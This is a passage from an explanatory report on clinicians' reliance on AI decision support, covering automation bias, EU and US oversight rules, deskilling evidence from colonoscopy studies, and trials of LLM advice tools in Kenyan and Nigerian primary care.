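High override rates are also ambiguous. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of older prescribing software, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those alerts were of little use, but clinicians who dismiss nearly all of them can easily dismiss an important one. Setting staff a target for raising or lowering the rate would be a mistake. A sudden change in the rate is more useful, because it gives the hospital a reason to check whether the software, the patients or the staff have changed.

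### Eighty-seven nurses in Romania

A hospital in western Romania has gone further than most in checking how nurses use AI output. Its early-warning software continuously scores adult patients for signs of getting worse and sends alerts to the nursing station. Nurses must document that they verified the output, name the tool and its version, tell the patient about the AI where required, and report any output that doesn't fit the patient. They must also keep patient data out of unapproved AI tools.

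In *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use*, Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues (2026) audited ten alerts for each of 87 nurses on 16 wards. About half of the nurses (50.6%) met every requirement every time. In 148 of the 870 cases, the output didn't fit the patient, either because all the recorded vital signs were normal or because the nurse's own note contradicted it. Of the 61 nurses who had at least one such case, 38 reported every one. The other 23 left at least one unreported, although the hospital had a clear rule and staff knew it audited their records.

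Among nurses who had taken a course on AI rules and data protection, 70.3% met every requirement, compared with 36.0% of the others. But nurses were not randomly assigned to the course, and those who took it were much more likely to have a degree. After statistical adjustment for such differences, trained nurses still had about twice the odds of full compliance, but the confidence interval ran from slightly lower odds to nearly five times higher.

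Nurses' scores on a test of the rules predicted compliance much better. This result is less impressive because the test and the audit drew on the same rules. The nurses also took the test after the period that the audit covered, so some may have learned the rules by following them. Tănase and colleagues acknowledge that a study that examines everyone at about the same time can't show what caused what.

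The results on ward support are more relevant to workplace culture. The researchers counted four kinds of support on each ward: an AI "champion", visible written instructions, specially trained users and regular feedback from audits. On wards with none of these, 22.2% of nurses complied fully, compared with 83.3% on wards with all four. The association between support and compliance was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the nurses' training, knowledge and other characteristics.

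Compliance also varied widely between nurses but very little between wards, which accounted for about 3% of the variation. If ward culture strongly shaped how nurses handled alerts, we would expect nurses on the same ward to be more alike. But each ward had only three to nine participants, all the wards followed the same hospital procedure, and the study did not measure ward culture directly. The result therefore casts only some doubt on AI champions.

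More importantly, the audit measured record-keeping rather than judgment, and a nurse could document every step and still follow a wrong alert. The researchers also did not measure the software's accuracy. An alert could be right even when all the vital signs were normal, since the software is supposed to give early warning.

The hospital does provide a good example of correcting people without punishing them. Its monitoring found that six of the nurses had put identifiable patient data into unapproved AI tools. The hospital recorded each case as a data breach and gave the nurses extra training, but did not discipline them. Its standard retraining is a two-hour refresher, after which each nurse reviews her own audited cases with the ward's AI champion. Each ward has one audit a year, which takes about 45 minutes per nurse.

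### Asking nurses before the hospital buys

Nurses can sometimes identify a tool's weaknesses before it reaches a patient. Before UC Davis introduced the BioButton, the chest sensor it later dropped, Beebe used a right in her union's contract to request a formal discussion. Scientific American reports that nurses wanted to know how the device would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to its alerts. Beebe says leaders had few clear answers but told the nurses that the device could help detect bleeding in the brain early. She objected that changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing are late signs of this kind of stroke. The device did not measure earlier signs, such as slurred speech and difficulty waking up.

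Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, had doctors but no nurses on his team until the chief nursing officer objected. His advice is now to "ask nurses first, doctors second". At Mount Sinai in New York, anyone on staff can propose an AI tool. A wound-care nurse suggested one that predicts which patients will develop bedsores, and its use is high, partly because she trains her colleagues to use it. High use is a good sign that the tool fits the work, but it doesn't show that nurses question its predictions. They might well question the tool less because a colleague they respect proposed it.

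Joyce and colleagues report that Bryan Health, another US system, has separate groups review proposed tools from clinical, technical, legal, quality and data perspectives. Each group has its own 12-question assessment. A frontline nurse could add practical questions to the clinical group's assessment, such as who answers an alert at night and what staff can do when they disagree with it.

Banner Health, based in Arizona, also considers who will use the tool. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner scrutinizes every AI tool before trainees get it, and that its president of academic delivery warns that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. An educator interviewed by the AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, explains why trainees may need separate rules. An AI that lists possible diagnoses may suit a practicing doctor, but trainees must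 first learn to make their own list.

Banner also reserves some checks for people, such as going back to the original pathology report, an example an executive gives in Becker's Hospital Review's *Banner Health bears down on strategy amid uncertainty*. The same habit would have exposed the invented electromyogram in the Lahore case. A hospital that names specific checks like this tells clinicians much more than one that just asks them to "keep a human in the loop".

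### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers of high-risk AI must design it so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of this bias, and disregard or reverse its output. A separate article requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

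The law protects the ability to override the AI only for those the hospital assigns to oversee it, not for every nurse. A hospital could assign that role to physicians, and a nurse in Beebe's position might then still have to ask for approval.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

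| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Support the AI literacy of staff | February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
| Human oversight of high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Romanian hospital's oversight rules were therefore its own, adopted in anticipation of the Act. Only the Act's literacy duty applied directly to the hospital during the study.

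Lawmakers have since weakened that duty. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives both versions. Organizations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The stated reasons were that a strict duty did not suit every organization and was a burden, especially for smaller ones. A hospital could probably comply by offering a reasonable course, whether or not its nurses could spot a wrong alert afterwards.

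The Commission could also narrow the oversight rules for medical devices. By August 2027, it must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that some of the Act's requirements need not apply in full. It may limit Article 14 in this way, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26.

Enforcing any of this will be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that an override button exists and that staff have read a warning about automation bias, but neither shows that staff would reject wrong advice. The unwarned students in Vicente and Matute's experiment knew roughly how often the AI failed and still followed its mistakes.

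### What American rules require

The United States has no equivalent general law. Joyce and colleagues report that several federal agencies share oversight and that many administrative and documentation tools fall outside federal regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical decision support software as medical devices. Other software is exempt under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 if it meets several conditions, including that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely primarily on them. The law treats clinicians' ability to check the advice as a safeguard but doesn't require evidence that they do check it.

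The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in 2025. The guidance covers staff training, monitoring and the confidential reporting of AI safety events. Joyce and colleagues note that these events include unsafe recommendations and near misses. A nurse could therefore report a dangerous recommendation even if she caught it before it did any harm.

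States are adding their own laws. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates, but this requirement doesn't stop an employer from penalizing them for overriding the AI. A much older California law forbids hospitals to retaliate against staff who complain about the quality of care. It would probably protect Beebe if she reported the sepsis software, but it doesn't allow her to skip the blood test.

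## Will clinicians keep the skills they need to question AI?

It is not yet clear whether clinicians who work with AI will keep the skills they need to question it. In the best-known study, experienced doctors in Poland found fewer precancerous growths when working without AI after their clinics introduced it. Studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline.

Clinicians who lose skill also get worse at correcting the AI. In the earlier worked example, the clinician who was best at judging advice reached 91.5% accuracy with the AI's help. If that clinician's unaided accuracy fell from 75% to 60% and they handled disagreements as before, their accuracy with the AI's help would fall to 87.6%, which is worse than the AI alone.

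*Deskilling* is the loss of a clinician's skill through reliance on AI. For example, an endoscopist (a doctor who performs colonoscopies) might stop noticing flat polyps that she used to find. *Never-skilling* is a trainee's failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work, as when a trainee has always waited for the software to mark the polyp. *Mis-skilling* is learning the AI's errors, such as the belief that a kind of growth the software ignores is harmless. A hospital can detect deskilling by comparing a doctor's results with her earlier ones, but a never-skilled trainee has no earlier results to compare, and a mis-skilled trainee may feel confident.

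In a survey of US health workers, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI (cited in Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*).

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021. Because the clinics were in a randomized trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. This let the researchers compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

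All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

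The six-point fall in the adenoma detection rate across the 1,443 colonoscopies without AI was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). If the fall reflects missed growths, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found.

The missed growths were probably not the most dangerous ones. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm.

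### What else could explain the fall?

The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, since the reason for the colonoscopy was missing from the records in more than a third of cases.

A change in Polish health care is harder to dismiss. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients who had been able to wait may have been less likely to have adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried, but the study didn't record how long they spent inspecting each bowel. They may not have been busier overall, because the extra patients took up time previously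 used for screening.

The season could also have affected detection. The first period was mostly in autumn and the second in winter, and the study had no clinics without AI to show whether detection fell there as well.

The results with AI give these explanations some support. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had without it in the autumn. That difference could be due to chance, but we would expect it if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that randomized trials may exaggerate the software's benefit, because using it on some days makes doctors worse on days without it.

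The drop was largest in the two clinics that started with the highest detection rates. This may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. But that would explain a drop across all four clinics only if the autumn results had been unusually good for the group as a whole.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues make a similar point, arguing that such experienced doctors were unlikely to have changed for unrelated reasons. They suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of ability, and might be easier to reverse. They described their study as hypothesis-generating, which seems right, in a reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), a letter of the same title.

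### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a repeat of the Polish study. In this trial, thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

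| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results without AI had changed significantly. A fall as large as the one in Poland looks unlikely for the experienced doctors, but the data are still consistent with a fall of about five points. The less experienced doctors averaged 17 more months of practice in the last phase than in the first, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

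The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect is temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. The Norwegian trial also did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, and the adenomas missed in Poland may have been mostly small.

A Japanese study casts some doubt on the idea of a temporary effect. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a center that had installed the software in half of its endoscopy units, so colonoscopies with and without AI took place side by side, as in Poland. Over three years and 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, though they might have improved anyway with practice. An editorial, *Long-term learning and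 not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the study team included developers of the software. It also says the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, although all 19 endoscopists in the Polish study were veterans.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In the data, doctors working without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those using it, and also found more of the larger adenomas. If distraction is the reason, the harm comes from using AI rather than from losing skill. But the study was not randomized, and the patients examined without AI may have been sicker in ways that matching missed.

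### Students who believed a false explanation

Never-skilling is harder to study, because it can take years to see what a trainee has failed to learn. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, studied an effect that can be measured sooner. They gave 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to 111 students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations. They randomly assigned a third of the students to see no explanation, a third to see correct AI-generated explanations, and a third to see plausible but false ones. Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*, reports the results.

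| | No explanation | Correct explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the false explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (three-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

The false explanations clearly misled students, while the small gain from correct ones could be due to chance. Teng and colleagues conclude that, for novices, the risk from plausible misinformation outweighs the benefit of correct explanations.

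However, these students had very little skill to begin with. If the questions had five options, as such questions often do, guessing would give 20%, about what students scored without help. It is also puzzling that students who saw correct explanations scored only 23%, when those who saw false explanations chose the answer the explanations supported about 64% of the time. Perhaps the correct explanations made their answer less obvious than the false ones did. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence that false explanations do harm than that correct ones don't help. In another randomized trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with an LLM diagnosed more accurately than either students without one or the LLM alone.

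Neither result shows what the students learned, because measuring learning requires a later test without AI. In Teng's trial, students who saw false explanations were about as confident when wrong as when right. Mis-skilling might well begin this way, but without a later test we can't tell whether the error lasted. The tutoring experiment described earlier did include such a test. Even students whose AI tutor gave answers on request did slightly better on it than students who had studied without AI, which is weak evidence against never-skilling.

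### When should trainees start using AI?

Some educators want trainees to learn to reason unaided before they use AI. Others would start early, under supervision.

The argument for waiting is that beginners can't yet tell when the AI is wrong. An editorial summarized in BMJ Group's *Overreliance on AI risks eroding new and future doctors’ critical thinking* says students and new doctors lack the experience to probe AI's advice. They may also rely on it most. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that those early in their careers often responded to every alert from the polyp-detection software, while most of those late in their careers had stopped using it. Working without the software helps the late-career endoscopists keep their own skills, but they may miss some correct alerts.

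The argument for starting early rests partly on a study by Xin and colleagues. It followed 372 senior medical students who used AI during a year of clinical rotations, supervised by experienced clinicians. Students who engaged more with AI later reported higher AI literacy, and those with higher AI literacy tended to score higher for critical thinking. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares this study with Teng's trial and suggests that supervision may explain why Xin's students fared better. That is plausible, but Xin's students rated themselves and were further along in their training than Teng's.

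Pedersen and colleagues would also give polyp software to trainees first, since only the less experienced doctors found more polyps with it. Making learners wait to use AI may not be realistic. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* cites an Austrian survey of 438 students in which 80% had already used AI for their studies.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Warm, in *Deskilling and Automation Bias*, proposes that students write a progress note unaided and then compare it with an LLM's version. First-year students could do this, which would satisfy both sides. The order of work within each task may matter more than the year students first use AI. Sánchez proposes a trial that could help settle when to introduce it. Researchers would randomly assign whole residency programs to give trainees AI early or not, then test the trainees on difficult cases without it.

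### Practice and audits without AI

Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills. Some schools, such as the University of British Columbia, restrict students' use of AI. Other measures are still mostly proposals. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule regular work with the AI switched off, and to audit performance separately with and without it. Warm suggests simulations in which an automated system for controlling blood pressure during anesthesia sometimes loses its data, so that trainees must notice and take over. The editorial in the BMJ Group's journal calls for supervised exams without AI.

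No published evaluation appears to show that any of these measures preserves skill. The Polish study gives some reason for doubt, because its endoscopists still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without the software after it arrived. If the decline was real, that much work without AI did not prevent it. Practice might do better if doctors were told what they missed. They could practice on recorded colonoscopies, without withholding a useful tool from patients.

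Auditing unaided skill requires many procedures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like Poland's, from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and another 820 from afterwards. The Polish endoscopists each did about 40 in three months, so collecting 820 from one doctor would take around five years. A hospital could therefore audit a whole department this way, but not an individual. Testing individuals on recorded cases with known polyps would be much faster, though people may concentrate harder when they know they are being tested. Sánchez also favors auditing unaided skill, but says nobody knows how often to do it or how small a change it could detect, and he treats it as a question for research.

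### Skills that medicine might safely lose

Doctors have lost skills before without obvious harm. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, who once worried that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery. This is one surgeon's recollection, but the general point is reasonable, because preserving a skill that nobody needs leaves less time to learn something else.

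Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who can count on AI to spot polyps may spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. The researchers consider this shift safe only if hospitals preserve the skills clinicians need when the AI is absent or misleading.

A skill is safer to lose if clinicians without it would still notice the tool's failures. A surgeon doesn't have to be good at open surgery to see that a patient is bleeding, but only someone who can find polyps unaided is likely to notice one that the software has missed. Adjusting the dose of heparin, a blood thinner, falls in between. Warm notes that many residents no longer do it because nurses' protocols or AI systems have taken over. Blood tests will usually reveal a wrong dose, so it is probably acceptable for most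 doctors to lose this skill, as long as someone in the hospital can still manage the unusual patient for whom the protocol doesn't work.

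## Where health workers are scarce, how should money be split between people and technology?

Clinics that are short of staff should probably spend most of any new money on people and supplies, even if they also buy AI. In a large Kenyan trial, running a language model that checked clinicians' work cost about four US cents per patient. Clinicians with access to the model wrote better notes and treatment plans, but the trial did not show that their patients did better. Because the model costs so little, the harder decision is how much to spend on the staff, tests and drugs needed to act on its advice.

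### Care without a senior opinion

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Healthcare Digital's *Why Bill Gates & OpenAI Invest in AI Healthcare in Africa* quotes OpenAI's figure that the region is short of about 5.6 million health workers. In Kenya, much primary care comes from clinical officers, mid-level practitioners with a three-year diploma. They treat almost everyone, from infants with fevers to adults with high blood pressure, often with no senior colleague to ask. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, says her team may see five or six patients an hour.

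In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had reached the health system, so access to a clinic does not guarantee good care. An LLM could give clinical officers the second opinion they lack, but these models learn mostly from text from rich countries. They may be wrong about which diseases are common locally or recommend drugs that the clinic doesn't stock. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* notes that models perform differently on African medical questions than on US-style exam questions, and that few tests reflect conditions in poorly resourced clinics.

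There is even less evidence from Latin America. Sánchez searched the region's main medical databases in Spanish and Portuguese and found no study from there that qualified for his review, such as one comparing clinicians with and without AI. He found mostly overviews, ethical commentaries, surveys and models tested on old records. He did not search theses, hospital reports or unindexed journals, so qualifying studies may exist. For now, a health ministry in Ecuador would have to rely largely on results from places like Kenya and Nigeria.

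### The trial in Nairobi

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Its software, AI Consult, sends what a clinical officer types to GPT-4o, which checks it for problems and returns a colored signal. Green means no concern, yellow means a minor concern, and red means a critical one, such as missing vital signs or an unsafe prescription.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and safety events such as a missed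 diagnosis or a death.

| | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 | |
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 | |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospitalization or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

An odds ratio below 1 favors the AI, but both intervals include 1, so the differences could be due to chance. The researchers estimate that the AI prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from preventing 13 to causing one.

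The AI clearly improved the written record. Six Kenyan family physicians graded 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with AI. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of this improvement may not have changed what happened to the patient. The AI group did no better at prescribing antibiotics for fever, diagnosing high blood pressure or identifying malnourished children.

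The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, because the researchers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, its senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment, so even much better decisions may barely change their outcomes.

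### More failures in the raw count, fewer after adjustment

NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77. Before adjustment, there were slightly more failures with AI.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics, which was possible because the researchers randomized clinical officers, not patients. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If the AI group had more of its patients at clinics where treatment often fails, its overall failure rate could be higher even if the AI reduced failures at every clinic.

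An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic that sees sicker people. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, so it is the fairer comparison.

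In the real trial, the estimates favored the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. However, the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average, which makes the clinics look more alike. Agweyu and colleagues don't discuss the reversal, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Differences between individual officers could also have contributed, if a few with high failure rates saw many patients.

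### A thousand red alerts

The most worrying result is how officers handled good advice. The physician panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts.

| | Cases out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Advice mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Advice neutral | 40 |
| Advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 42 |
| Officer followed the advice fully | 195 |
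| Officer followed it partly | 573 |
| Officer did not follow it | 232 |
| Panel judged the officer's decision justified | 284 |
| Panel judged the officer's decision unjustified | 716 |

About 92% of the advice was safe and appropriate, but the panel thought officers had handled it wrongly in 71.6% of cases. Officers rejected the advice outright only 232 times, so these 716 cases were not all rejections of good advice. According to a figure caption, the panel assessed whether the decision to follow the advice or not was clinically justified, but neither the caption nor the paper's methods section gives criteria for "justified".

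At least 289 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have been cases where the officer followed the advice partly, because there were only 427 full acceptances and outright rejections combined. If the panel approved of nearly all the full acceptances, which seems likely given how good the advice was, the number is about 484 or more. A common mistake may have been to do only part of what the alert called for, such as stopping an unnecessary antibiotic but not arranging a follow-up visit.

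This looks like under-reliance on a large scale. But the panel was not present at the consultations, and officers may have had good reasons they didn't record, such as a patient being unable to pay for a test.

The researchers say little about why officers acted this way. They note that the trial offered no incentives to use the AI, and that officers' uneven engagement with it may have weakened its effect on patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study at Penda, suggests more specific causes. Some officers wrote up visits late, when the patient might already have gone to collect medicine. Others had already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Some alerts were also wrong. One officer complained that the AI marked injections red even after the notes said the patient was vomiting and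 could not keep medicine down.

Officers have also accepted advice they should have rejected. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by many of the same researchers as the trial, examined 1,469 records from 2024, when Penda used an earlier version of the software. The AI's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but officers left their notes unchanged in 62%. The AI also made actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these ended up in the final record. Simply urging officers to follow the AI more often could therefore increase commission errors.

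### What coaching may have added

Korom and colleagues found that officers with AI made fewer errors, but those officers also had a lot of human help. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025, and about half of the clinicians were randomly assigned to use AI Consult. Physicians who did not know which visits involved AI rated a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Based on these figures, treatment errors would have fallen from about 57% of visits to 49%.

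In the first month, clinicians received initial training but no organized coaching. Penda then noticed that they were leaving many red alerts unresolved, so it chose a respected clinician at each clinic as a "peer champion" to give advice and weekly feedback. Managers explained the tool's strengths and limits, and teaching sessions covered real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert. Each clinician with AI also saw how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues.

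| Type of error | Reduction with AI in the first month | Reduction with AI after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. That share fell to 20% among clinicians with AI. It stayed around 40% among those without it, for whom the software recorded alerts but didn't display them.

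Coaching probably helped, but the study can't show how much. During the first month, Penda also sped up the software and adjusted its alerts, and clinicians had more practice with it by the second part of the study. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap. More importantly, Penda coached only the clinicians who had AI. Regular feedback on their notes might have reduced the other clinicians' errors too.

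In 2019 and 2020, Penda combined simple reminders, based on fixed rules rather than an LLM, with other efforts to improve quality. Within a year, the share of care that followed guidelines rose from 40%, the national average, to over 90%. There was no control group, and the reminders covered only some common conditions, but the result suggests that good supervision and basic software can achieve a lot.

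There are other reasons to be cautious about the 2025 results. OpenAI, whose model Penda used, funded the study and employed some of the researchers. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* warns that the reported reductions may be inflated because error rates were unusually high to begin with and the study measured diagnostic errors in a non-standard way. Patients also reported similar results in the two groups. After seeing a clinician with AI, 3.8% did not feel better, compared with 4.3% after seeing one without.

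### Doctors who met the patient saw less benefit

In both Penda studies, physicians judged the quality of care by reading notes. A study in Nigeria found that doctors who had examined the patient could reach a different conclusion.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, worked with 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano. The workers have three years of training, much like Kenya's clinical officers, though theirs focuses on basic and preventive care. For each of 660 patients, a worker drafted a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and could revise the plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. (Because of an early software error, the ratings cover only about 450 patients.)

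The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they said the LLM helped them provide better care. But the on-site doctors found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that share by only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. Missing medicines became slightly less common, down 2.5 points from 38%, but tests unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

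Academic physicians who read the notes for 59 of these patients judged that the AI reduced the share of plans with errors by 15.8 percentage points, while the on-site doctors put the reduction at 3.6 points for the same patients. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academic physicians may have known more about long-term risks, particularly from high blood pressure, or that the on-site doctors may have known things about the patients that were not in the notes. If the second explanation is right, the Kenyan panels may also have overestimated how much the AI improved care.

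The Nigerian workers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. Judged against the on-site doctor's plan, 53% of the LLM's recommendations would have improved the worker's plan, 35% would have made it worse, and the rest were unclear. Workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have improved their plans and 34% of those that would have made them worse. Their ability to tell the two apart was close to zero (signal detection *d′* of about 0.10), and they leaned toward rejecting advice (*c* of about +0.37). The researchers had trained them to treat the feedback as potentially flawed and adopt only what they agreed with, but this did not make them selective. However, the on-site doctors' plans may have been wrong in some cases, and the workers knew that their own plans would not be used to treat patients.

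### One clinic's budget

Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year at 16 clinics, or 25,000 per clinic. At four cents a visit, running the model would cost an average clinic $1,000 a year.

Antibiotic spending in the trial averaged $3.85 per patient without AI. In Nigeria, a basic test for anemia or a urinary infection cost 50 cents. Neither study reports staff costs, so the budget below assumes that a clinical officer costs $4 an hour and works 2,000 hours a year. It also assumes seven officers, since Penda employs a little over 100 across its clinics. The course is as long as the one the Lahore physicians took, and the coaching hours are a guess at what Penda's approach would require.

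| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 25,000 visits × $3.85 | $96,250 |
| Seven clinical officers | 14,000 hours × $4 | $56,000 |
| One basic test per patient | 25,000 × $0.50 | $12,500 |
| AI model | 25,000 visits × $0.04 | $1,000 |
| AI course | 7 officers × 20 hours × $4 | $560 |
| Weekly coaching | 325 hours × $4 | $1,300 |

The model, course and coaching together cost $2,860, or less than 2% of the budget. On these assumptions, an eighth officer would cost $8,000 a year, enough to run the model for eight years.

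Savings on antibiotics might cover the cost of the AI. In the trial, antibiotic costs were 15 cents per patient lower with AI after adjustment, which would save $3,750 a year at this clinic (95% confidence interval $1,000 to $6,250). But Penda's patients pay in cash or through insurance, so much of the saving may go to them or their insurers while the clinic pays for the AI.

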